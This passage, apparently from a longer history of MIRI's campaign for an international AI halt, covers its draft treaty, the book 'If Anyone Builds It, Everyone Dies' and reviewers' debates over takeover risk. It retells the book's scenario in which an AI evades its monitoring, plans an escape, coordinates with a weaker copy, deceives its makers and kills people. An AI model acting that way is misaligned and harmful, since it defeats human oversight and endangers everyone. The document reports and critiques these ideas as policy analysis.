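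Researchers outside MIRI found similar gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, notes that the field had many mechanisms but little clarity about how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. It also says researchers had barely examined many practical questions, which made feasibility hard to judge. Nobody has yet tried such a system between hostile states, so the team's confidence rests on designs and analogies with arms control.

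### The four trajectories

Barnett and Scher compared the off switch and halt with three other courses that AI development might take. They rated how much of each danger every course involved:

| | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Permanent bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
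| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In a US national project, the American government would build superintelligence before anyone else and use it to stop its rivals. Aschenbrenner, whom MIRI had answered in 2024, is one of the plan's best-known advocates. The plan requires the United States to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war with a frightened China and align the resulting system. Barnett and Scher thought that successfully aligning it would be a miracle, and they doubted that the winner would use such power well.

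Under light-touch regulation, private companies would continue much as they do now. Barnett and Scher expected them to race one another, lose their models to foreign spies and release dangerous ones for anyone to download. They argued that biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against, in response to others' hope that defensive technology will keep up. They also did not think the arrangement would last, because governments would take more control once AI clearly mattered to national security.

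The sabotage scenario resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Each great power slows down because the others threaten to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. For this to work, countries must be able to see one another's progress and interfere in time. AI companies would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign intelligence agencies. Barnett and Scher were interested in the idea but feared it would be unstable and lead to escalation.

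These ratings are judgements, and the low risk of war assigned to a halt looks generous. The risk is low if nearly every country accepts the halt, but if the great powers had to impose it on a country that refused, the danger could be much closer to that of sabotage. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt is hard to arrange, delays the benefits of AI and is an incomplete strategy, because people would still have to work out how to develop AI safely afterwards.

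### The draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025 and put a draft treaty online with it. The team's November text develops the same idea at greater length and is meant as an example that governments would have to renegotiate. The United States and China would lead the agreement and hope that every other country joined. Their representatives would form an Executive Council that could act only when both countries agreed. A technical body under the council would carry out inspections and update the rules.

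Most of the rules depend on compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a rule applies to a training run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The main limits are:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, the developer must first report the run and let inspectors see all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model begins to look dangerous.
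- **Below 10²² FLOP**, no approval is necessary.
- **For models that already exist**, further training may use at most 10²³ FLOP.
- **For clusters**, any connected set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, a common kind of AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them. They chose a low limit on the size of training runs because setting it too high might lead to extinction. The technical body could still allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. People could also keep using existing models, so the team wants to monitor chips rather than destroy them.

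Factories would make new AI chips only under supervision, and the Council could limit how many they made each year. Owners could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Owners would need approval to transfer chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

#### Research and inspections

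A limit on computation would not work for long if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The agreement therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and how to make them, and on ways to spread a training run over many hidden sites. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

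Officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in organizations that used to do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical. They think this is few enough to watch. Their precedents include American law on nuclear secrets, which automatically restricts some information even if a private citizen discovers it. They acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether that law violates freedom of speech. They also call their proposed research ban regrettable and normally a bad idea.

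Monitored data centres would always have inspectors on site. Given credible evidence of a secret site, the Council could order a "challenge inspection", and the country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

The draft has an obvious weakness in that the Council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft has both countries continue their own spying and receive everything the technical body learns. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would learn less from it than from an inspection.

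#### Outsiders and the way out

Countries that stayed outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and they would need permission to buy other advanced chips from members. They could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although members might later forbid that too. Scher and colleagues hope access to chips will persuade countries to join, with sanctions for those that need more pressure.

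A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, which in practice would mean giving up most of its AI industry. Other members could still act against it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and there was a consensus that their methods worked on superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision. They reject a short halt in which AI systems quickly finish the alignment research. They argue that the early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem, and that people would have to trust more capable ones before they knew how to align them.

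None of these conditions appears in the articles. The Council could relax the limits whenever its members agreed, so the United States and China could end the halt early if both lost patience. Either country could also keep the halt going for as long as it liked by refusing any change.

### GPT-4 and sixteen chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. That is 20 times the agreement's ceiling and 2,000 times the amount at which monitoring begins. OpenAI could not train GPT-4 again, though people could still use the existing model. Any further training of it could use at most 10²³ FLOP, 0.5 per cent of the original amount. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026), a short guide to the agreement, counts about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, with GPT-4 as the first. The halt would therefore prevent companies from repeating many of their past training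 runs, as well as from carrying out larger ones.

The size limit on clusters is meant to make secret training too slow. The calculation for somebody who keeps exactly 16 H100s at home, the most anyone may have without registering them, is as follows:

1. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the agreement's standard measure. It is about twice as fast in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that developers can also use for training.
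2. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 50 per cent utilization, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips complete about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic.
3. At that speed they reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the ceiling in two years. In 16-bit arithmetic they would take about four years to reach the ceiling.

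The same cluster would take 40 years to match GPT-4's training. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do it in less than two and a half days. So the limit works well against hobbyists, and the main danger comes from large undeclared clusters.

### Whether cheats could hide their chips

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find the largest clusters first. Their timetable is close to the time each size of cluster would need to reach the ceiling:

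| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors should know of all larger clusters by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Clusters of 10,000 chips or more are hard to hide, because they need large buildings, power lines and cooling that satellites can see. Most of the world's AI chips are in such clusters. The chips in a cluster of 1,000 H100s draw only 0.7 megawatts, so inspectors would depend much more on sales records, interviews and informers to find it. Scher and colleagues say that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

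The timetable leaves gaps between its steps. Five hundred hidden H100s could reach the ceiling in 23 days, but inspectors might not find them until day 100. The articles give each country 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix's estimate for the search for the smallest clusters is two years. A single run slightly above the ceiling would probably not be a disaster, since the team set the ceiling at a level where it did not expect models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous. The gaps matter more if a hidden cluster keeps running.

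A cheater could also divide its chips among many small sites. The agreement tries to prevent this by treating chips working on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are. It also limits the memory in each unregistered set of chips and bans research on training across separate sites. These rules help inspectors who have already noticed something suspicious, but from outside, a member of the public with 16 chips could look much like a cheater with one sixteenth of a secret cluster.

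Many chips may already be difficult to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. They therefore reject a cheaper plan to track only newly made chips. Although new chips will soon outnumber old ones, the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the world's total.

### Better algorithms

Hidden chips become more dangerous if researchers learn to do more with them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued during a halt, after one year 16 chips could do in eight months what had taken them two years, and after two years they could do it in less than three months. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would have to lower the size limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and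 to fewer than two after two years.

Governments would soon have to consider home computers. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines, so a cluster of 16 equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. At the same rate of progress, a single home computer could do what the cluster originally did after about four years. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor everyone's computer, but certain that they should not.

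The same trend makes the comparison with GPT-4 less reassuring. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability would have fallen by a factor of about 19 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the agreement's publication, so a training run at the ceiling in late 2025 might have produced a model about as capable as the original GPT-4. The ceiling can keep models from becoming more capable only if research stops too.

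This is why the team considers the research ban essential. The approved list of methods would also prevent developers from using a forbidden discovery in a monitored run, and the technical body would test new models to see whether training with 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP was producing more capable models than before. Its director could tighten the limits immediately, but keeping them tighter for more than thirty days would require the Council's agreement.

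None of this deals well with a sudden discovery. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of seven at once, equal to nearly two years of typical progress. A few people with ordinary computers might find something similar, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a group would be much harder to notice than a large project. They also admit that a very different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

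The agreement also allows people to keep running existing models. A capable enough model could help discover better algorithms on permitted chips, a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI more capable. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to this research. If they could, the team warned, inspectors would have to check what every model was being asked to do, which might be impossible. Models have improved a good deal since then, so a government that signed this draft now could not rely on the 2025 judgement. The team also gives the improvement of models as a reason for not waiting.

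### Whether China would join

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They argue that the two countries' leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten both countries. That is plausible for a leader who accepts MIRI's view of alignment, but a leader who expects to control the system would see it as an advantage that the other country was trying to take away.

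The draft includes terms meant to make joining attractive to Beijing. China would have the same veto as the United States, approve large training runs in America and receive all the inspectors' information. The United States would also give up its technological lead. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections without signing as a state, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

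But China would have to accept a weaker position in hardware. The agreement restricts research on better AI chips and their manufacture, and either member of the Council could block sales of chip-making machines. China's emerging chip industry would have to stop trying to catch up. American negotiators would probably welcome this, but it might lead Chinese negotiators to refuse to sign.

Some evidence suggests that the US and Chinese governments can agree about AI. China signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and in 2024 the two governments reached an understanding that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. Both show that Beijing will discuss the dangers and accept common language about them. But neither required China to give up a profitable technology or admit foreign inspectors, so they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a halt. Large-scale smuggling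 shows that buyers in China badly want advanced chips, but it is also weak evidence of how their government would respond to limits that applied to the US too.

A halt by the United States alone would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would reach their level within perhaps a couple of years. Barnett and Scher still thought an American halt might be a useful first step, because the sacrifice would show that Washington was serious.

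Scher and colleagues also presented a shorter version of the agreement at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. MIRI's guide that May kept the same limits and described how governments might reach them in stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, begin counting their own chips and start research on verification.
2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other about powerful systems and give notice before large training runs.
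3. They negotiate limits, test the inspections together and turn the result into a binding agreement that other countries can join.

The first two stages would suit most incrementalists, and the two governments could carry them out without reaching the third. MIRI does not expect the governments to adopt the full agreement without earlier steps toward it. It thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could quickly create the necessary political will.

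### Enforcement and the risk of war

The agreement would allow members to use force against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. Members should normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. If these failed, a member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

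Yudkowsky had accepted the same possibility in *TIME*. Scher and colleagues say openly that the deterrent is central to the agreement, and argue that a clear rule is safer than an unspoken threat because governments know in advance what will provoke an attack. Abecassis, a co-author, elsewhere calls the arrangement a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances former enemies have formed against a common danger.

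The draft's precedents are less comforting. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to damage Iran's nuclear programme, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American-led pressure on Iraq ended in a bombing campaign in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons, and sanctions did not stop it.

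An attack on a nuclear power would be far more dangerous, and the agreement depends most on two of them, the United States and China. A member can strike without the Council's permission. The Council reviews the strike afterwards, but it can condemn the strike only if both the United States and China agree. If either country broke the agreement, the other would have to choose between accepting the breach and risking a war. Scher and colleagues reply that good inspections and a shared fear of superintelligence should prevent the situation from reaching that point. Critics who doubt that the fear is shared will also doubt that the threat of attack would deter a breach, because a leader who thinks an AI project is safe may not believe that anyone would start a war over it.

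The same measures could give governments more power over their own citizens, as Belrose had warned when she opposed a global pause. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse centralized chips and the tracking of researchers. They propose international control, narrow powers and openness, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. Their main reply is that without a halt, one to ten people might gain control of an aligned superintelligence and could keep it forever. This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks a company may soon align such a system. MIRI considers that very unlikely, so its own reason for accepting the risk of tyranny must be that the alternative is extinction.

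## 2025: the book and its reception among safety researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. It was the short popular book that Duleba had planned the year before, and MIRI built most of its public work in 2025 around it. In the first part, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge at all like today's, a qualification the title omits. In the second part they tell a story of how this might happen, and in the third they say what governments and readers should do.

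### The argument and the story

The forecaster Peter Wildeford summarized the book in his review. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, adopted the summary in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to another critic whose title uses the common abbreviation for the book. The argument restates MIRI's earlier case in six steps:

1. Machines can surpass people at everything.
2. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they cannot choose what a system will want.
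3. A system trained to be generally competent acquires goals of its own as a side effect, and these will not match human values.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligence would therefore remove people without hating them.
5. Developers get one try, because a failure would kill everyone.
6. No company can build superintelligence safely by any method now in sight, however careful it is, so governments have to stop all of them.

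The book concentrates on the second and third steps. Scott Alexander retells its main example in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep its users chatting. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with delight all day. With one small complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and talks to those. With another, meaningless strings of text affect Mink much as opioids affect people, exciting it more than any conversation does, and it spends eternity receiving them.

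Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict any of these outcomes. They expect many such complications at once, so nobody could guess the final goal from what the company trained for. Mink would meanwhile tell its makers that it wanted pleasant chats with people, because training rewards that answer.

In the book's longer story, a company discovers that its AI, Sable, thinks much better when it runs on far more chips at once. During a test on hard mathematics problems, Sable develops a way of thinking that the company's monitoring does not catch. It plans an escape and passes its intentions to the weaker version the company sells to the public. Copies of Sable then steal money, rent computers and release a virus that gives people cancer a month after a mild cold. Humanity hands over huge amounts of computing power in the hope of a cure. Sable does most of this before it is fully superintelligent,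 because it does not yet know how to align a more powerful successor with its own goals.

### What the authors ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty that bans further AI progress. Nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, which is half the limit in the draft agreement that MIRI's governance team published two months later. The other terms, including military strikes as a last resort and a ban on research into more efficient training, match that draft and Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the halt to last for decades.

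The book added advice for individual readers. It urges political leaders to say openly that they would stop if the other major powers did, and everyone else to talk to people they know, protest, vote and, if they are journalists, report on the subject well. Its minimum request of a government that is not yet convinced is the off switch, which it presents as a worthwhile first step but not a solution.

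### Reach

In a fundraising appeal late in the year, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had become a *New York Times* bestseller and that millions of people had viewed interviews and appearances by its authors. It said that several members of Congress had told MIRI the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers seemed more productive than a year earlier. *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, a round-up of early reactions, includes praise from well outside the field, including from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. MIRI spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned from sales, and said it had never meant the book to make money.

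The bestseller list is the strongest of these measures, though it shows how a book ranked against others, not how many people read it. The remarks from Congress are much weaker evidence, because MIRI reported them while asking for donations and a politician can compliment an author without changing a vote. MIRI itself thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence and said it did not yet know how far the conversations would lead to action.

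Other changes that year may have had little to do with the book. MIRI noticed that journalists now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence, but great improvements in AI systems and warnings from other well-known scientists since 2023 may also explain this. Public hostility to AI was older than the book. Alexander wrote before publication that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion were against AI, for reasons that included lost jobs, cheating students and data centres' water use. No one can tell how many people signed the Statement on Superintelligence that October because of the book.

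### Five reviewers who already worried about AI

The book's intended readers knew little about AI, but many of its most detailed reviews came from people who had thought about the danger for years. Almost all of these reviewers agreed that the danger was serious. They disagreed with the book, and with each other, about how likely extinction was and what to do.

Alexander called himself a boring moderate and put the chance of doom below 25 per cent. He thought the proposed treaty was about the right response if the book's assumptions were true, and compared it to existing arms control. He himself worked on smaller goals, such as making OpenAI more transparent. As he described them, incrementalists see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. They want to help responsible companies stay in the race, and to decide what to do next when the danger is closer and easier to understand.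 He guessed that MIRI's figure was 95 to 99 per cent.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he recommended the book's first two parts as the best explanation of the risk for a general audience, and suggested skipping the third. He would have supported the weaker thesis that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that society should demand an extremely low risk of extinction from AI developers, and that the developers are not on track to show they can meet that demand. He found incremental measures much more promising than a halt.

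Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote a short negative review. In a paragraph that readers quote under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that the ban is extremely unlikely to happen, distracts from more concrete work, and could do harm if governments carried it out badly. For example, stopping only the leading companies would let others catch up, so more companies would be racing when development resumed.

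Bensinger, who wrote the reply, thought MacAskill was fairly content with the present course. MacAskill answered that he was not. He had put the chance of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent, called the situation crazy, and thought it would be extremely valuable to be able to slow AI down later. But he wanted to try everything that helps a little, starting with the easy measures. He leaned, without much confidence, towards thinking that faster development at present was mildly good. He worried most about the period when AI systems take over AI research. He reasoned that if this period began sooner, fewer chips would be available, so progress should be less explosive, and society would have noticed the danger earlier.

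Clara Collier wrote the harshest of the five reviews, *More Was Possible*, for *Asterisk* magazine. She counts herself among those who seriously worry about superintelligence, and wrote that future systems would have a real chance of taking over the world. But she thought the book was less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts and called its rules for chips draconian.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came closest to agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares. In his own *Book Review*, he wanted only to add "probably" before "dies" in their thesis. Yet in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a survey of other people's reviews, he called them overconfident and said he did not endorse their extreme demand. He believed that lesser changes could do more good than they thought.

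| | Is the risk large? | Is extinction nearly certain? | Should governments halt AI now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Yes, but below 25 per cent | No | Sensible on the authors' assumptions, which he does not share |
| Shlegeris | Yes | No | No, prefers incremental measures |
| MacAskill | Yes, 1 to 10 per cent for a takeover | No | No, but wants the option to slow down |
| Collier | Yes | No | No, rejects the proposed chip rules |
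| Mowshowitz | Yes, extinction is probable | No | Does not endorse the book's demand |

These five prominent writers are not a representative sample of the field. Some other reviewers agreed more with MIRI. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90 per cent of the book.

### Can researchers learn enough from weaker systems?

Most of the disagreement about whether extinction is nearly certain is about what happens before superintelligence arrives. Shlegeris was fairly sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But he complained that Yudkowsky and Soares often drop this condition, and he expected the world to be very different by then. Powerful AI might have been in use for years, and researchers would be far more used to seeing their systems do harmful things that nobody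 intended. The conclusion that everyone will die requires that none of these changes affect the outcome, and Shlegeris found almost nothing in the book about this. He thought the years before superintelligence would offer many chances to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them.

Collier criticized the same gap in discussing the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She argued that this is a reason for despair only if existing AI is so unlike superintelligence that studying it teaches nothing. That would be plausible after a fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from below the human level to far above it, but she saw little sign of one coming. She thought AI had improved quickly but along fairly predictable curves, and that Yudkowsky had been wrong to expect it to jump from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time. She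 argued that people will have more than one shot if progress stays continuous.

She also thought the book used today's systems inconsistently. It argues that AI is likely to have alien goals because developers grow it in an opaque way, but Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. It mentions "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that turned jealous and hostile towards a reporter in 2023, but not that developers have since made such behaviour very rare. Collier agreed that the methods used on Sydney might fail on more capable systems, but she objected to treating present AI as evidence of danger and then dismissing research on it.

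Alexander had a related complaint about the story of Sable, whose sudden gain from running on more chips struck him as a convenient invention. He had helped with *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form in which several competing systems improve over several years. Sable's new technique moves the plot from that kind of future to one where a single AI abruptly becomes dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares believe such a jump is likely, he wrote, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have defended it.

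Yudkowsky told Collier, in response to an earlier version of her essay, that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Harms defended this claim at greater length. He knows Yudkowsky's position well, but he was speaking for himself and guessing at what Yudkowsky would say. He pointed out that Sable cannot improve itself much until after people have lost control, and said Yudkowsky and Soares chose this deliberately to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the result would be the same if there were thousands of superhuman systems instead of one.

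Harms then denied that MIRI considers present research irrelevant, calling it "insufficient" instead. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid discovered late. Earlier spaceflight has taught engineers a lot that would help them deflect it, but they still get only one attempt, because a miss kills everyone. Beating a weaker AI that tried to take over would be useful practice on an easier problem, but it would not give anyone experience with a system strong enough to succeed.

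He added that the practice might mislead, because an AI too weak to seize power gains nothing from plotting to, and the first system that seriously schemes may also be the first able to succeed. He called this a hard call and did not base his argument on it.

Harms is right that gradual progress does not provide a second attempt once a system has taken over. But Collier's hope requires only that work on earlier systems make the first decisive attempt much more likely to succeed, and Harms accepts that such work would help. Their remaining disagreement is about how much of it would carry over, which nobody has measured. That uncertainty is a good reason to be afraid of building superintelligence, but it gives much less support to the claim that everyone will almost certainly die.

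In his answer to Bensinger, MacAskill argued that future researchers may have help from AI systems nearly as capable as people, and may gain time by keeping misaligned systems under control or making deals with them. He asked how anyone could be confident that all of this together would be too little. A reader asked in response why anyone should be confident that it would be enough. The reader's question is the better one for someone deciding whether to build the system, because the builder creates the risk. But it supports caution at any serious level of danger, and does not show that only a moratorium would reduce that danger.

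Defenders of the book also argued that people might not change course when warned. Harms noted that nobody expects a complete lack of warning, and said developers were already seeing a steady trickle of bad signs without changing course. In the book, officials might decide to be cautious for a while, until foreign spies steal a copy of the AI and more reckless people run it. Mowshowitz agreed that warnings were going unheeded and that even "slow" progress was very fast. But he thought AI would take years to get from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein, called this a major source of hope, and wrote that even months could achieve a lot if people used them well. Jeffrey Ladish, whom he quotes, suggested that AI agents between those levels might help with alignment research.

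Both sides conceded some points. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier acknowledged that she had been wrong to say the book depends on an extreme intelligence explosion, but she maintained that its story needs a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms later apologized to MacAskill for dismissing his distinction between kinds of misalignment, which Harms now called vital. MacAskill had drawn it because an imperfectly aligned system might not seize power even when it could. Harms studies corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI, and he could see how slow, careful work might turn a roughly corrigible system into a fully corrigible one. He did not believe that developers would end up with a roughly corrigible system by default, but he now better understood why others were hopeful.

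### Probability, feasibility and manner

Estimates of the risk explain part of the division over a halt. MacAskill noted that someone could put the danger at 10 per cent and still think that only a global moratorium would lower it, but he knew nobody who held that view. People who expected partial measures to work generally gave lower probabilities too. Mowshowitz was an exception, since he thought extinction probable but still saw more value in small steps than Yudkowsky and Soares did. His case suggests that beliefs about what partial measures can achieve mattered at least as much as estimates of the risk.

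Alexander had little doubt that the major powers could run a decent arms-control system if they agreed to one, but he wished the book had said more about how to reach that agreement. Collier reported that mainstream safety organizations thought the chip rules were impossible to carry out and would ruin the world economy. Harms asked how monitoring could do that when few private owners have enough chips to be monitored. He accepted that a halt would mean giving up future gains, but said this was different from making people poorer. His reply did not address whether Washington and Beijing would adopt the rules.

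Reviewers also disagreed about how the book made its case, and their views did not line up neatly with whether they supported a halt. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book ought to be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. Shlegeris enjoyed the writing but worried about the authors as public representatives of AI safety, partly because they know little about experimental work on current systems. MacAskill described talking to a potential donor rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor took the danger seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which the donor considered a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was a big part of the reason.

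Mowshowitz defended the authors' bluntness even where he disagreed with them. If they believe moderate measures cannot save anyone, he wrote, they should say so, and people with more faith in those measures should say that. Alexander observed that each side sincerely believes its own message and also thinks that message is better publicity. He considered the book a long shot, but he remembered having the same doubts about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which went on to bring many talented students into the field.

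In a private exchange that Bensinger published under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Shlegeris tried to work out how much they disagreed. Bensinger listed what he now took to be common ground with MacAskill: the companies are irresponsible, governments should get very involved and monitor computing power, and the world might want a halt at some point. He said MIRI cared far more about these points than about whether the risk was nearer 20 to 50 per cent or much higher. Shlegeris agreed that the weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but thought it fair to criticize the stronger claim that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre their book on. Bensinger's list left out what governments should do now. MIRI wanted them to stop AI development, while MacAskill leaned slightly towards speeding it up.

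## 2025–2026: the groups, money and bills behind a ban

In October 2025, a month after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should not lift until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead. The statement had more than 32,000 signatures in an early count. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

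The statement is stronger than the one-sentence warning of May 2023 because it names a policy. But it has no date, compute threshold or list of forbidden work. Someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years can sign it and still want companies to train larger models now. Soares signed, although he would have worded it differently.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that carrying out the statement would require a global authority with almost unchecked power. He also did not see how research could continue under a ban that lasted until superintelligence was safe. Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. Tegmark has a point that a demand can come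 before a law. However, the lack of definitions also allowed so many people to sign together, and some of them would probably have disagreed about an actual bill.

The statement gave campaigners a list of respectable names from both left and right, which they used repeatedly. In January 2026, Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, opened a debate there by asking what the government was doing towards an international moratorium. According to the record at Parallel Parliament (2026), he thanked ControlAI for its support. The next month, he cited the statement at the start of his argument in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. In June, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, cited the statement in the magazine Persuasion as evidence that the coalition for a ban was broader than many people realized.

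### A ban on superintelligence and a halt to frontier training

The groups that want to stop superintelligence do not all want to stop the same work:

| | What it wants to stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Frontier AI development everywhere | Use of existing models and small, monitored training runs |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence, and work that leads towards it | Other AI, including for defence |
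| Future of Life Institute's statement | Superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| PauseAI | AI more capable than people, until developers can make it safely | AI below that level |
| Stop the AI Race | More powerful models, once every major company agrees to stop | Everything, until they all agree |

StopAI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. It is separate from Stop the AI Race, which organizes marches in San Francisco.

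On its website, MIRI asks for an "urgent, international pause on frontier AI development", though its draft agreement has no end date. ControlAI asks for something narrower. In September 2026, Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that he wanted governments to prohibit only autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. He did not want to slow all AI, which he considers vital for defence, science and the economy.

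MIRI's draft agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would forbid a company from training a programming assistant with ten times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, because that is far above the cap. A simple ban on superintelligence would require someone to judge beforehand whether the assistant might turn out to be superintelligent. MIRI's limit on computation is meant to avoid that judgement.

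One of the statement's signers wanted the prohibition to cover AGI as well, because a system with the full range of human abilities might need only more hardware to surpass everyone. If he is right, a ban that applies only above the human level might take effect too late. MIRI's ceiling avoids this problem, but it is much harder to win support for because it would have prevented GPT-4, which millions of people have used without coming to any obvious harm.

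ControlAI and MIRI also disagree about who should enforce the rules. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China an equal veto on a joint council. Miotti rejects a global regulator and wants a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it. The coalition would rely on the West's control of the chip supply. In Persuasion he pointed out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. He suggested export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against countries that refused. This resembles what Bourgon proposed to the Senate in 2023. A Western coalition could start without Beijing, but China would have much less reason to cooperate than under MIRI's later draft.

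### MIRI's money

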